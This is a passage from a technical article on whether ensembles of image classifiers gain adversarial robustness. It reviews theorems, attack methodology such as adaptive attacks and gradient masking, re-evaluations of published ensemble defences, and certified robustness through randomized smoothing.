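An attack that fools only the second classifier succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$. The condition on $\alpha$ keeps this below $\lambda$, the penalty for perturbing an input, so the attacker loses more than it gains. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the range of permitted values of $\alpha$ shrinks to nothing, so the theorem doesn't cover adversarial risk as defined here, where perturbations within the limit carry no penalty. It also doesn't guarantee anything about two networks trained the same way, because its second classifier is built specifically to counter attacks on the first. Stronger attacks later broke the practical defence that Pinot and colleagues based on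 the theorem.

When there are only two classes and the attacker faces no penalty for perturbing an input, some deterministic rule always does at least as well as the random draw. Suppose the draw picks one of three spam filters with equal probability, and compare it with three fixed rules that flag an email if at least one, at least two, or all three filters flag it. If the attacker can get a spam email past two filters at once but never all three, the draw errs with probability 2/3, and two of the three rules fail. For every other email, spam or not, the fraction of rules that fail also equals the draw's probability of error. The average risk of the three rules therefore equals the risk of the draw, so at least one rule is no worse than the draw. For randomized ensembles and for classifiers that add noise, *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia,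 Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of deterministic classifiers that contains one at least as good as the randomized classifier.

The majority rule fails whenever the attacker can fool at least half the members, so its risk can be up to twice that of picking a member uniformly at random. But if the attacker can never fool half of them, its risk is zero. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) turns a randomized classifier into a deterministic one by fixing several random draws in advance and always taking the majority of their answers.

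With three classes, randomness can be necessary. Suppose pictures of a frog, a cat and a dog are equally common, and an attacker can turn any two of them into the same blurry picture. A deterministic classifier gives each of the three blurry pictures one label. An animal is safe only if both of the blurry pictures it can become get its label, and then neither of the other two animals is safe. Every deterministic classifier therefore has a risk of at least 2/3.

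Now suppose member A labels the frog-cat blur "frog", the cat-dog blur "cat" and the dog-frog blur "dog", and member B gives each blur the other possible label. Each member alone has a risk of 1. But whichever animal the attacker starts from, no blur fools both members, so $P = 1$ and an even draw between them has a risk of 1/2. No vote or other fixed rule can achieve a risk that low. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to analyse problems with more than two classes, and concludes that randomization can play a crucial role in them.

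*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when both the classifier and the attacker may randomize, it does not matter which side moves first, and approximate equilibria exist. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers that add random noise to the input, which amounts to drawing a classifier from an infinite ensemble. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a perturbation of length $a$ can raise the chance of an error by at most $2\Phi(a/2\sigma)-1$. For a perturbation half as long as $\sigma$, that is about 20 percentage points. This limit requires no assumption about overlaps, but the noise itself causes some errors.

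### Independent failures and the attacker's search

One recent theorem seems to promise much larger gains. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one. They consider a majority vote among an odd number $k$ of these models and a rule that assigns a perturbation to each input. If each model errs on the perturbed inputs with probability at most $p < 1/2$, and the models' errors are independent, the vote errs with probability at most

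$$\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

This limit shrinks exponentially as more models vote. For $p = 0.3$, it is 38% with 11 models and 0.015% with 101. For $p = 0.1$, it is 0.4% with 11 models. Better members gain relatively more from voting, as in Condorcet's theorem, which rests on the same assumption.

Hsu and colleagues also prove a version that allows correlation up to $\rho$ between any two models' errors. As the vote grows, its limit approaches

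$$\frac{p(1-p)\rho}{p(1-p)\rho + (\tfrac12-p)^2}$$

For $p = 0.3$, this is below a single member's error of 0.3 only if $\rho$ is less than about 0.08. For $p = 0.1$, $\rho$ must be less than about 0.2. The different language models in Chen's trios had error correlations of 0.42 without any attacker trying to raise them.

The theorem can formally cover a white-box attack, since the rule that assigns perturbations may depend on every model. But the members' errors would have to be independent under the perturbations the attacker picks, and a white-box attacker looks for perturbations that make the members fail together.

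Suppose an attacker can choose from 100 perturbations, and each one independently has a 5% chance of fooling each of an ensemble's three members. Any perturbation fixed in advance defeats the majority vote on 0.7% of inputs. An attacker who tries all 100 finds one that fools at least two members on 52% of inputs, and an attacker who tries 1,000 succeeds on 99.9%. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values within the usual limit, so far more than 1,000 perturbations are available. Nearby perturbations have similar effects in real networks, so the example can't predict an actual risk, but it does show that independence under each separate perturbation gives little protection against a search.

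The experiments by Hsu and colleagues mostly test whether attacks on one reference model transfer to other models. On six data sets about subjects such as credit and reoffending, they attacked the best decision tree and ran the other near-optimal trees on the resulting inputs. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed more from the best tree's were generally more accurate on these inputs, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six data sets. This is useful to someone who can switch to another model after an attack, which is the defence Hsu and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't mean that the other trees are robust. When they attacked trees individually on three of the data sets, changing a single yes-or-no feature lowered the accuracy of all but one of the trees by at least 60 percentage points.

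The experiments also included joint attacks on up to ten trees, which searched for inputs that fool every chosen tree at once. Such inputs became harder to find as the number of trees grew. But an attacker can defeat a majority vote of nine trees by fooling only five, and can choose a different five for each input. Fooling all nine is harder, so the failure of a joint attack is not evidence that the vote would withstand an attacker. The theorem and these experiments support a claim about transfer, but they do not establish the vote's white-box risk.

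### Why disagreement bounds need fixed inputs

A similar problem limits the bounds of Theisen and colleagues, in which the ratio of disagreement to error caps a vote's relative gain. These bounds hold for any fixed distribution of inputs. An attacked test set meets that condition once someone has chosen one perturbation for each picture. All members and the vote then classify the same pictures, and one can count errors and disagreements as usual.

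Adversarial risk has no such common set of pictures. In its definition, the attacker's maximum sits inside the average over inputs, so the attacker chooses afresh for each classifier under test. Let $\bar\eta$ be the members' average adversarial risk, and let $\bar e$ be their average error on the pictures that the attacker perturbed to fool the vote. The absolute gain then splits into two parts:

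$$\bar\eta - R \ =\ (\bar\eta - \bar e) \ +\ (\bar e - R)$$

The part $\bar\eta - \bar e$ is what the attacker loses by having to use one perturbation against all the members. It can't be negative, because no perturbation hurts a member more than the worst one for that member. The part $\bar e - R$ is an ordinary gain from voting on a fixed set of pictures, and the disagreement bounds limit only this part.

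The three members with separate weaknesses show how much this can leave out. An attacker who can't fool their vote may as well leave the pictures unchanged. The members then make no errors and never disagree, yet the vote has reduced the risk from 1 to 0, so the whole gain lies in $\bar\eta - \bar e$. For random selection with even odds, the ordinary part of the gain is always zero, because the expected error on any picture is the members' average error. The 3.7-point gain of the five small networks therefore came entirely from the attacker's need to compromise among them.

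The ordinary part can also be negative. Theisen and colleagues' guarantee that a vote is no worse than its average member requires narrow wins to be at least as common as narrow losses, and an attacker who stops once a majority of members is fooled produces narrow losses. If the attacker fools exactly two of three members on three quarters of the inputs and none on the rest, the members' average error is 50%, while the vote's is 75%. Measuring an ensemble's gain in adversarial risk therefore requires attacking each member separately and then the ensemble as a whole.

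## Measuring the gain under attack

The measured gain is the ensemble's robustness under attack minus that of its members. An attack that fails to find a harmful perturbation makes a classifier look more robust than it is. This error would roughly cancel if it were equal for the members and the ensemble, but an attack that works well on one network often works badly on several at once, so a weak attack usually inflates the gain.

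### The test, step by step

1. Choose a baseline before running any attacks. Comparing the ensemble with its average member shows what combining adds. Comparing it with its best member shows whether someone who already has all the members should bother to combine them. Comparing it with a single model of the same total size shows whether the extra computation was well spent.
2. Attack each member alone, then run a white-box attack on the ensemble as a whole. Images perturbed to fool a single member measure only transfer.
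3. Fit the attack to the combination rule. A search for perturbations that defeat a score average can miss ones that defeat a majority vote or a random draw.
4. Raise the number of attack steps until robust accuracy stops falling, and start the search from several random points. Then try an attack that works differently, in case the first one is stuck.
5. Report both the absolute and the relative gain. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, so a gain of less than a point may be chance.

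An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that resisting non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient". The main reason is gradient masking. Projected gradient descent and similar attacks use the gradient to find changes to the input that raise the loss. When a defence masks its gradients, they no longer lead to harmful perturbations, so the attack fails even though such perturbations still exist.

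### Undefended networks seem to gain most

The apparent gain that Grefenstette and colleagues saw from pairing undefended networks, by score averaging, disappeared when they ran the attack for 500 steps instead of 20. They ran the longer test on copies saved at one point in training. At the end of training, the apparent gain under 20 steps was just as large:

| Networks | Attack steps | One network | Pair | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
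|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, end of training | 20 | 1% | 30% | 29 points | 29% |
| Undefended, saved copies | 20 | 9% | 38% | 29 points | 32% |
| Undefended, saved copies | 500 | 4% | 2% | −2 points | −2% |
| Adversarially trained separately | 500 | 44% | 47% | 3 points | 5% |

Under a 20-step attack, networks with almost no robustness gain 29 points from ensembling, and robust ones gain 3. After 500 steps, only the robust pair gains anything. So the claim that weaker members gain more can't hold over the whole range of robustness. If gains do shrink as members improve, they must first rise from zero and can start to shrink only once the members have some robustness of their own.

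A test needing less compute had already exposed the problem. Grefenstette and colleagues also ran every classifier on a fixed set of images perturbed to fool two other networks. The undefended pair classified 22% of these images correctly, compared with 30% under the 20-step white-box attack. A white-box attacker could use the same fixed images, so the pair's robust accuracy was at most 22%. Whenever perturbations made for other networks do more damage than a white-box attack, the white-box attack has failed. The adversarially trained classifiers showed no such reversal, scoring about 80% or more on the fixed images and 43% to 53% under the white-box attack.

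Running an attack for more steps is not always enough to measure robustness accurately. A second 500-step attack, with a different update rule, left the single undefended network at 16% robust accuracy and the pair at 13%. Using only that attack would have overestimated the single network's robust accuracy by a factor of four.

### How the baseline changes the gain

Grefenstette and colleagues trained two networks jointly, attacking the pair as one classifier during training. The pair reached 52% robust accuracy, 8 points above the 44% of a network trained alone, which is a 14% reduction in risk. In a jointly trained ensemble, the members' own robust accuracy can differ a lot from that of a network trained alone.

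They measured the members of a four-network joint ensemble one by one, doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy stopped falling:

| | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble | 87.6% | 49.7% |

The ensemble gains 14.5 points over its members' average robust accuracy of 35.2%, a relative gain of 22%, and 5.8 points over the best member, or 10% of that member's risk. Joint training never required the members to classify well on their own, and they came out as poor classifiers. Even the best is less accurate on clean images than a single adversarially trained network (84%). Part of the 14.5-point gain therefore reflects members that joint training made worse. Using this ensemble instead of one ordinary robust network would gain about 6 points.

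The 49.7% figure looks fairly solid. Grefenstette and colleagues tried several ways of aiming the attack at all four members and reported the strongest. Because converting scores to probabilities before averaging might mask the gradients, they also attacked the ensemble without that conversion, which gave 48.7%. They suggest that the ensemble does better than any of its members because each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, so its correct answers weigh more in the average, but they did not test this.

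### Members trained by different methods

In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied networks that were already robust, which is the range where the claim could hold. They used seven published kinds of adversarial training, including TRADES, which has an adjustable balance between clean accuracy and robustness, and MART, which takes into account whether the network classifies an image correctly. Standard adversarial training was the weakest of the seven. The main test was AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks that needs little tuning.

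Averaging the scores of three TRADES networks with different random starts raised robust accuracy from 54.1% to 56.4%, a relative gain of 5%. Averaging three MART networks raised it from 54.9% to 55.7%, a relative gain of 2%. MART was more robust before averaging and gained less by either measure, but the two methods started less than a point apart, which is too little to show a trend.

Mixing training methods made score averaging worse. Averaging the scores of one TRADES, one MART and one standard network gave a robust accuracy of 51.9%, almost the same as the average of the three members' robust accuracies (52.0%). On the images perturbed to fool this ensemble, the TRADES network was right 65.5% of the time and the MART network 66.8%, but the standard network only 48.8%. The standard network's large scores for wrong classes often outweighed two correct members. When the same three networks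 voted instead, robust accuracy was 57.4%, which is 2.5 points above the best member and 5.4 points above the members' average. The 5.4-point gain equals 11% of the members' average risk.

Majority voting can do worse than score averaging. Three TRADES networks reached 54.9% by voting and 56.4% by averaging. When members are similar, voting may lose more than it gains by ignoring their confidence.

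A less robust member can improve a vote if it fails differently from the others. Devvrit and colleagues started with the three TRADES networks, whose vote had 54.9% robust accuracy. When they replaced one with a standard network, which is 7 points less robust by itself, the vote rose to 56.0%. In another experiment, they kept two TRADES networks and retrained the third with less and less emphasis on robustness. The third network's own robust accuracy fell to about 50%, but the vote stayed between 56.9% and 57.6% (under somewhat weaker attacks).

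### Three copies of the same method

The closest thing to a direct test of the claim is a set of votes among three networks trained by the same method. The data set, the limit and the set of attacks are the same throughout, and only the members' robustness changes:

| Training method of all three | One network | Vote | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.10% | 54.15% | 5.1 points | 10% |
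| TRADES | 53.97% | 57.14% | 3.2 points | 7% |
| MART | 54.13% | 57.00% | 2.9 points | 6% |

Both gains fall as the members become more robust, as the stronger, relative reading of the claim predicts. However, these figures come from the first round of attacks. When Devvrit and colleagues attacked the TRADES vote with stronger methods, its robust accuracy fell to 54.9% and its gain fell from 3.2 points to 0.8, while the single TRADES network hardly changed. They report no such retest for the other two votes. The single standard network's robust accuracy fell from 49.1% to 46.9% under the stronger attacks, so the true gain of its vote could be larger or smaller than 5 points. The table is only suggestive, because the first round of attacks overstated the one gain that was retested.

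The same study measured how similar the members' weaknesses are. It attacked pairs of networks separately and computed the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations. A cosine of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and unrelated directions among 3,072 numbers give a cosine very close to 0. The averages under one of the two attacks used were:

| Pair of networks | Average cosine | Angle |
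|---|---|---|
| Two TRADES | 0.485 | 61° |
| Two MART | 0.477 | 62° |
| TRADES and MART | 0.365 | 69° |
| Two standard | 0.24 | 76° |
| TRADES and standard | 0.20 | 78° |

Networks trained by the same method are vulnerable in more similar directions than networks trained by different methods. The standard networks, which are the least robust, differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the rest, which fits their larger gain from voting. But the angle between two networks' worst perturbations is an indirect measure of shared vulnerability, because a perturbation between the two can fool both networks even when the angle is large. Measuring how often this happens requires attacking the ensemble.

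### Choosing the members

Testing every trio under a strong attack takes a lot of computation, so Devvrit and colleagues used a shortcut. They divided about 4,500 images among the seven networks and perturbed each image to fool only its assigned network. They scored each trio by the number of these perturbed images that at least two of its members still classified correctly. A trio scores well if its members are robust and if perturbations made for other networks rarely transfer to them.

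They then attacked each of the 35 trios as a whole to check the shortcut's ranking. Kendall's rank correlation was about 0.5, which means the shortcut ordered roughly three in four pairs of trios correctly. In each of three runs, the best trio was among the shortcut's top three. The shortcut is therefore good enough to draw up a shortlist, but its scores don't estimate robust accuracy, because the images it used hadn't been perturbed to fool a whole trio.

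Five of the best trios are listed below. AWP, HE, SAT and ATES are the other four training methods, and AWP is the most robust of the four.

| Members | Average member | Best member | Vote | Gain over average | Relative gain | Gain over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, AWP, HE | 53.0% | 57.6% | 59.8% | 6.8 points | 14% | 2.2 points |
| AWP, SAT, HE | 55.6% | 57.6% | 59.8% | 4.2 points | 9% | 2.2 points |
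| Standard, ATES, AWP | 52.8% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 6.6 points | 14% | 1.8 points |
| Standard, SAT, HE | 52.1% | 54.7% | 59.2% | 7.1 points | 15% | 4.5 points |
| ATES, SAT, HE | 54.4% | 54.7% | 59.2% | 4.8 points | 10% | 4.5 points |

Devvrit and colleagues point out that the trios containing AWP improve less on their best member than the trios without it, and attribute this to the weakness of AWP's partners. This contrast, which looks like another case of strong members gaining less, depends on the baseline. The trio in the fourth row differs from the one in the first row only in having AWP instead of SAT. Its gain over the best member is about half as large (2.2 points, down from 4.5), but its gain over the average member is nearly the same (6.8 points, down from 7.1), as is its relative gain (14%, down from 15%). A single strong member raises the best-member baseline without making the vote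 much less useful.

The table's gains over the average member do fall as the members improve, from 7.1 points for the trio with the weakest members to 4.2 for the trio with the strongest. This isn't good evidence either, because the table lists only the best-performing trios. Their votes all scored within a point of each other, so a trio with weaker members could make the list only by having a larger gain. A fair test would plot all 35 trios.

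The results show that the members' robustness doesn't determine the gain by itself. Three TRADES networks average 54.1%, and their vote gains 0.8 points. The ATES, SAT and HE networks have nearly the same average, 54.4%, but their vote gains 4.8 points. Training the members by different methods made the gain six times as large.

### Defences that failed when the attack improved

Many published ensemble defences showed gains only because of how they were tested. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) re-examined three that combine several weak defences in the hope that each would stop attacks the others missed. One of them runs a network on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image as an attack if the outputs differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy at detecting attacks on handwritten digits, but the attackers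 in that test did not know about the detector. The paper's new attacks took every part of the defence into account and succeeded on every image tested.

They measured the benefit of combining defences by how long a perturbation an attacker needs, instead of by robust accuracy. On digits, fooling the combined detector took a perturbation 23% longer than fooling the colour-reduction step alone. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations they found for the combination were shorter than those for colour reduction alone. A different defence, with one general classifier and many specialists, required perturbations 81% longer than an undefended network did, but the changes were still imperceptible.

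Their third case combined three independently invented detectors and flagged an image if any of them did. The required length rose by 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. This increase is also relative to an undefended network, so it includes whatever one detector would have achieved alone. He and colleagues conclude that evading all three was only slightly harder than evading the strongest alone. Transfer between detectors helps explain this. Images made to evade one detector also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair, and in over 90% of cases when the other was the weakest detector.

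In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, three of them ensembles. The defences' inventors had already tested nearly all of them against attacks they considered adaptive.

One of the three trained its members to disagree about which wrong classes were most likely. Its reported robust accuracy was 48%, measured with ten attack steps and a perturbation limit of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.6/255). Larger steps alone reduced this to 26%, 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Adding more steps had no further effect, so the search seemed to have converged. Repeating it from three random starting points gave 7%. A different attack, which starts with a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, gave 5%, and a few repetitions gave 0%. Accuracy that has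 stopped falling under one attack can still fall under another, so the fourth step of the test continues past the first plateau.

In the second ensemble, each member had a different yes-or-no task, and the class was determined by the pattern of answers, as in an error-correcting code. Its robust accuracy at the usual limit fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The original results already showed that the attack had failed, because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% with a limit of 0.5. An attacker who may change every value by half the full range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% with ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to unstable arithmetic in the way the defence combined its members.

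For the third, a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision, they began with a crude attack that treated the vote as an average of scores. They knew this was the wrong target, but the attack still cut robust accuracy to 1.5%. Even a poorly matched attack shows that a defense is vulnerable if it succeeds, because the perturbations it finds are real, but its failure is very little evidence of robustness.

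Tramèr and colleagues note that they refuted the evaluations, and that some version of these ideas might still help. Later work found little robustness in the ensembles of that generation. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu tested ensembles designed to reduce transfer between members, combining the members by averaging probabilities, averaging raw scores, or majority vote. Most had robust accuracy at or near zero on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.02, well under the usual 0.031. When members are trained to have different gradients, those gradients tend to cancel out when an attack adds them up, so the attack stalls. Yu and colleagues avoided this by changing each member's weight during the search. They also found that an averaged ensemble could fail while most of its eight members were still right, so an attack that has to fool a majority would miss some failures.

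### An attack aimed at the wrong quantity

Pinot and colleagues reported a robustness gain from selecting a member at random, but the gain turned out to be false. They had paired an adversarially trained network with a second one trained on images perturbed to fool the first, and they tested the pair with a standard attack adapted to raise the members' average loss. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* showed why raising the average loss is the wrong way to attack such an ensemble, even though it seems the natural choice when the defender draws a member at random.

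Suppose an image is a point on a map, and an attacker can move it up to 1 unit. Moving it 0.8 units north fools member A, and moving it 0.8 units east fools member B. If the ensemble picks one of the two members at random with equal probability, going straight north or straight east fools it half the time. An attack on the average loss may instead move the point north-east, to 0.71 units north and 0.71 units east, which fools neither member. The test then counts the ensemble as perfectly robust on that image.

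Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack that goes through the members one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the chance of a correct answer. For a small network design on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Classifier and attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The adversarially trained network alone | 45.7% |
| Random pair, attack on the average loss | 61.1% |
| Random pair, attack fitted to the draw | 40.7% |

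An apparent gain of 15 points became a loss of 5. With four other network designs, apparent gains of 9 to 12 points became losses of 3 to 6. The least robust of the five designs had the largest apparent gain, so here too a faulty test made weak members seem to benefit most.

The ensemble drew the robust network about 90% of the time. If the attacker can always fool the second network without becoming less effective against the first, accuracy should be 90% of 45.7%, or 41%, which is close to the measured result. The second network seems to have contributed nothing, and the best policy was to use the robust network every time.

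Ten random restarts, which normally strengthen an attack, raised the pair's apparent robust accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%. The attack kept the perturbation with the highest average loss, which can fool fewer members than one with a lower average loss. Adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling is therefore useful only once the attack has the right objective.

An attack that doesn't match how the ensemble combines its members can also inflate the measured robustness of a majority vote. Devvrit and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their voting ensembles in two ways, first as if the members' scores were added and then with a method matched to the vote. For three TRADES networks, robust accuracy was 58.9% under the first attack and 54.9% under the second. For a mixture of standard, MART and TRADES networks, it was 65.2% and 57.4%. The first attack overstated robust accuracy by 4 points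 for the TRADES networks and about 8 for the mixture, so it also exaggerated the benefit of variety.

### Two recent cases

Newer defences have repeated the problem in less obvious forms. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, feeds a single network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's intermediate layers. It withstood several leading attacks, and perturbations made to change an image's predicted class looked like the new class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

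*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) found that the defence was nonetheless masking its gradients. Under adaptive attacks, its robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures correct a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation that made the defence look even weaker, so re-evaluations need checking too. Some robustness remains on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would be right only 1% of the time, but it is a small part of what the defence's original evaluation indicated.

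In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) design their ensemble to obscure its gradients. They train five networks with different amounts of noise and add more noise to each image at the time of use. They acknowledge that hidden gradients can create a false sense of security, so they combine the method with a certified defence.

The CEAR evaluation attacked one network at a time, never the ensemble as a whole, and measured how often the resulting images succeeded across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.03, the success rate was 46% for CEAR and 60% for an earlier ensemble. These two figures give a reasonable comparison of how well perturbations transfer within each ensemble. The single-network baseline had a success rate of 97%, but under a white-box attack, run directly on the network being tested. Even an undefended ensemble could do better than that baseline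 if it faced only transfer attacks.

The choice of attacks is also a concern. Sadig and colleagues used three gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack but omitted the fourth in the standard suite, a random search that needs no gradients. That attack is the obvious check on a defence that hides its gradients.

Low transfer between members is weak evidence of robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag examined three networks trained to resist each other's perturbations. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the images perturbed to fool another member, but none of the images perturbed to fool itself. When the ensemble chose among the three at random, its robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit was 43% under the attack on the average loss and 15% under the fitted attack. CEAR's 46% is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a white-box attacker could achieve. CEAR's certified results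 don't have this weakness because they rest on a proof.

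## Measuring the gain in certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within some distance changes a classifier's answer, so a weak attack can't inflate a gain measured with certificates. But the proven distance may be smaller than the true one, for a single classifier or an ensemble. Most of the results below use randomized smoothing, which computes a separate certified radius for every input.

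### How randomized smoothing certifies a radius

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one. The new classifier answers with the class that the base classifier picks most often when random noise blurs the input. For the frog picture, the procedure is:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The class that the base classifier picks most often is the candidate.
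2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the base classifier picks the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above 1/2, return the candidate with the certified radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, give no answer.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses these settings. The certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the share of noisy copies on which the candidate class wins, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a candidate that wins on 84% of noisy copies has a radius of 0.5, and one that wins on 97.7% has a radius of 1.0.

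The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the picture by a distance $r$ moves all its noisy copies by $r$. The candidate class loses the most probability if the boundary between it and the other classes is a flat plane perpendicular to the move. Its probability then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above 1/2 as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover the attacks in the earlier tests, and the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

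Two measures summarize certified robustness on a test set. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. Average certified radius is the mean radius over all images, counting an image as zero if the classifier gets it wrong or abstains. The relative gain in average certified radius is the percentage increase over a single member, not the share of failures removed.

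The number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if the base classifier picks the candidate on all 100,000 copies, the lower bound $p$ is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

### Ten members against one

The proof makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it also holds when the base classifier is an ensemble that averages its members' scores.

Horváth and colleagues compared three ways of training the members. Gaussian training only adds noise to the training images. Consistency training also penalizes a network whose predictions differ between noisy copies of one image. SmoothAdv combines noise with adversarial training. The ten members of each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. On CIFAR-10, average certified radius changed as follows between one member and ten:

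| Training | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.450 → 0.541 (+20%) | 0.535 → 0.648 (+21%) | 0.532 → 0.607 (+14%) |
| Consistency | 0.546 → 0.583 (+7%) | 0.708 → 0.756 (+7%) | 0.778 → 0.809 (+4%) |
| SmoothAdv | 0.527 → 0.560 (+6%) | 0.707 → 0.730 (+3%) | 0.844 → 0.855 (+1%) |

At every noise level, the Gaussian members start with the smallest radius and gain the most, in both absolute and relative terms. Each comparison uses the single member that did best on separate validation images.

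Each figure comes from only 500 test images, but chance probably doesn't explain why ensembles gained more with Gaussian training than with Consistency training. Horváth and colleagues also trained 50 smaller networks with each method and grouped them into ensembles of five. The ensembles' radius was larger than the average network's by 15% with Gaussian training (0.499 against 0.435) and by 5% with Consistency training (0.545 against 0.520). The standard deviation across networks or ensembles was at most 0.005.

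They found the same order on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with three members and $\sigma = 1$:

| Training | Single network reported | Members' average | Three members | Gain over reported network | Gain over average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.875 | 0.848 | 0.968 | 11% | 14% |
| Consistency | 1.022 | 1.006 | 1.108 | 8% | 10% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.011 | 0.980 | 1.065 | 5% | 9% |

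The measured gain again depends on the baseline. The baseline Gaussian network has a larger radius than any of the three listed members, whose radii range from 0.839 to 0.856. The SmoothAdv members were trained against attacks of different strengths, and one of them, with a radius of 0.927, was much less robust than the others. When measured against the average member, the SmoothAdv ensemble's gain is almost as large as the Consistency ensemble's.

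*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar contrast from an earlier experiment with different members. Its method, SWEEN, combined six networks of different depths, using weights fitted to data. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's average radius was 18% larger than the best member's under Gaussian training (0.680 versus 0.574) and 7% larger under MACER, a training method that directly enlarges certified radii (0.751 versus 0.701). Horváth and colleagues object that SWEEN's calculation doesn't fully account for sampling error, so its radii are not guarantees for individual images. That would be a serious defect in a safety claim, but it probably affects both training methods and so does little to weaken the evidence for the contrast between them.

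### Starting robustness does not fix the gain

At $\sigma = 0.5$, Consistency and SmoothAdv members are almost equally robust, at 0.708 and 0.707, but the Consistency ensemble gains twice as much as the SmoothAdv ensemble. The members' robustness alone therefore does not determine the gain.

Certified accuracy at two radii makes the point more strongly:

| Training | One member, radius 0.25 | Ten members, radius 0.25 | One member, radius 1.0 | Ten members, radius 1.0 |
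|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 54.2% | 60.4% | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| Consistency | 54.8% | 59.0% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 47.6% | 48.6% | 37.2% | 38.8% |

At radius 1.0, the ensembles add 7.8, 2.6 and 1.6 points as their members become more robust, which is 10%, 4% and 3% of the members' failures. At radius 0.25, however, the SmoothAdv member is the least robust of the three and still gains the least, only 1.0 point against 6.2 for Gaussian training. One point is only five images, so the smallest differences mean little. But the training methods rank the same way by gain at both radii even though their ranking by robustness changes, so the gain seems to depend more on how the members were trained than on how robust they are.

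### What the variance formula predicts

Horváth and colleagues explain the gain through the margin, which is the winning class's score minus a rival's. Noise makes each member's margin fluctuate from one copy of an image to the next, and the average of several margins fluctuates less. If $k$ members' margins each have variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $\zeta$, the variance of the average is

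$$\frac{kv + k(k-1)\zeta v}{k^2} = v\cdot\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

The remaining fraction of the variance tends to the correlation $\zeta$ as members are added. Ten members leave 10% of the variance when $\zeta = 0$ and 91% when $\zeta = 0.9$.

To turn this into a radius, suppose there are two classes and the margin under noise follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The right class wins with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, so the certified radius is $\sigma m/s$. If all members have the same $m$ and $s$, averaging leaves $m$ alone and shrinks $s$, which multiplies the radius by

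$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+\zeta(k-1)}}$$

This factor does not depend on the margin $m$. With the correlation fixed, radii of 0.2 and 1.0 grow by the same percentage, so the stronger member has the larger absolute gain. Greater robustness therefore does not by itself reduce the percentage gain or the absolute gain.

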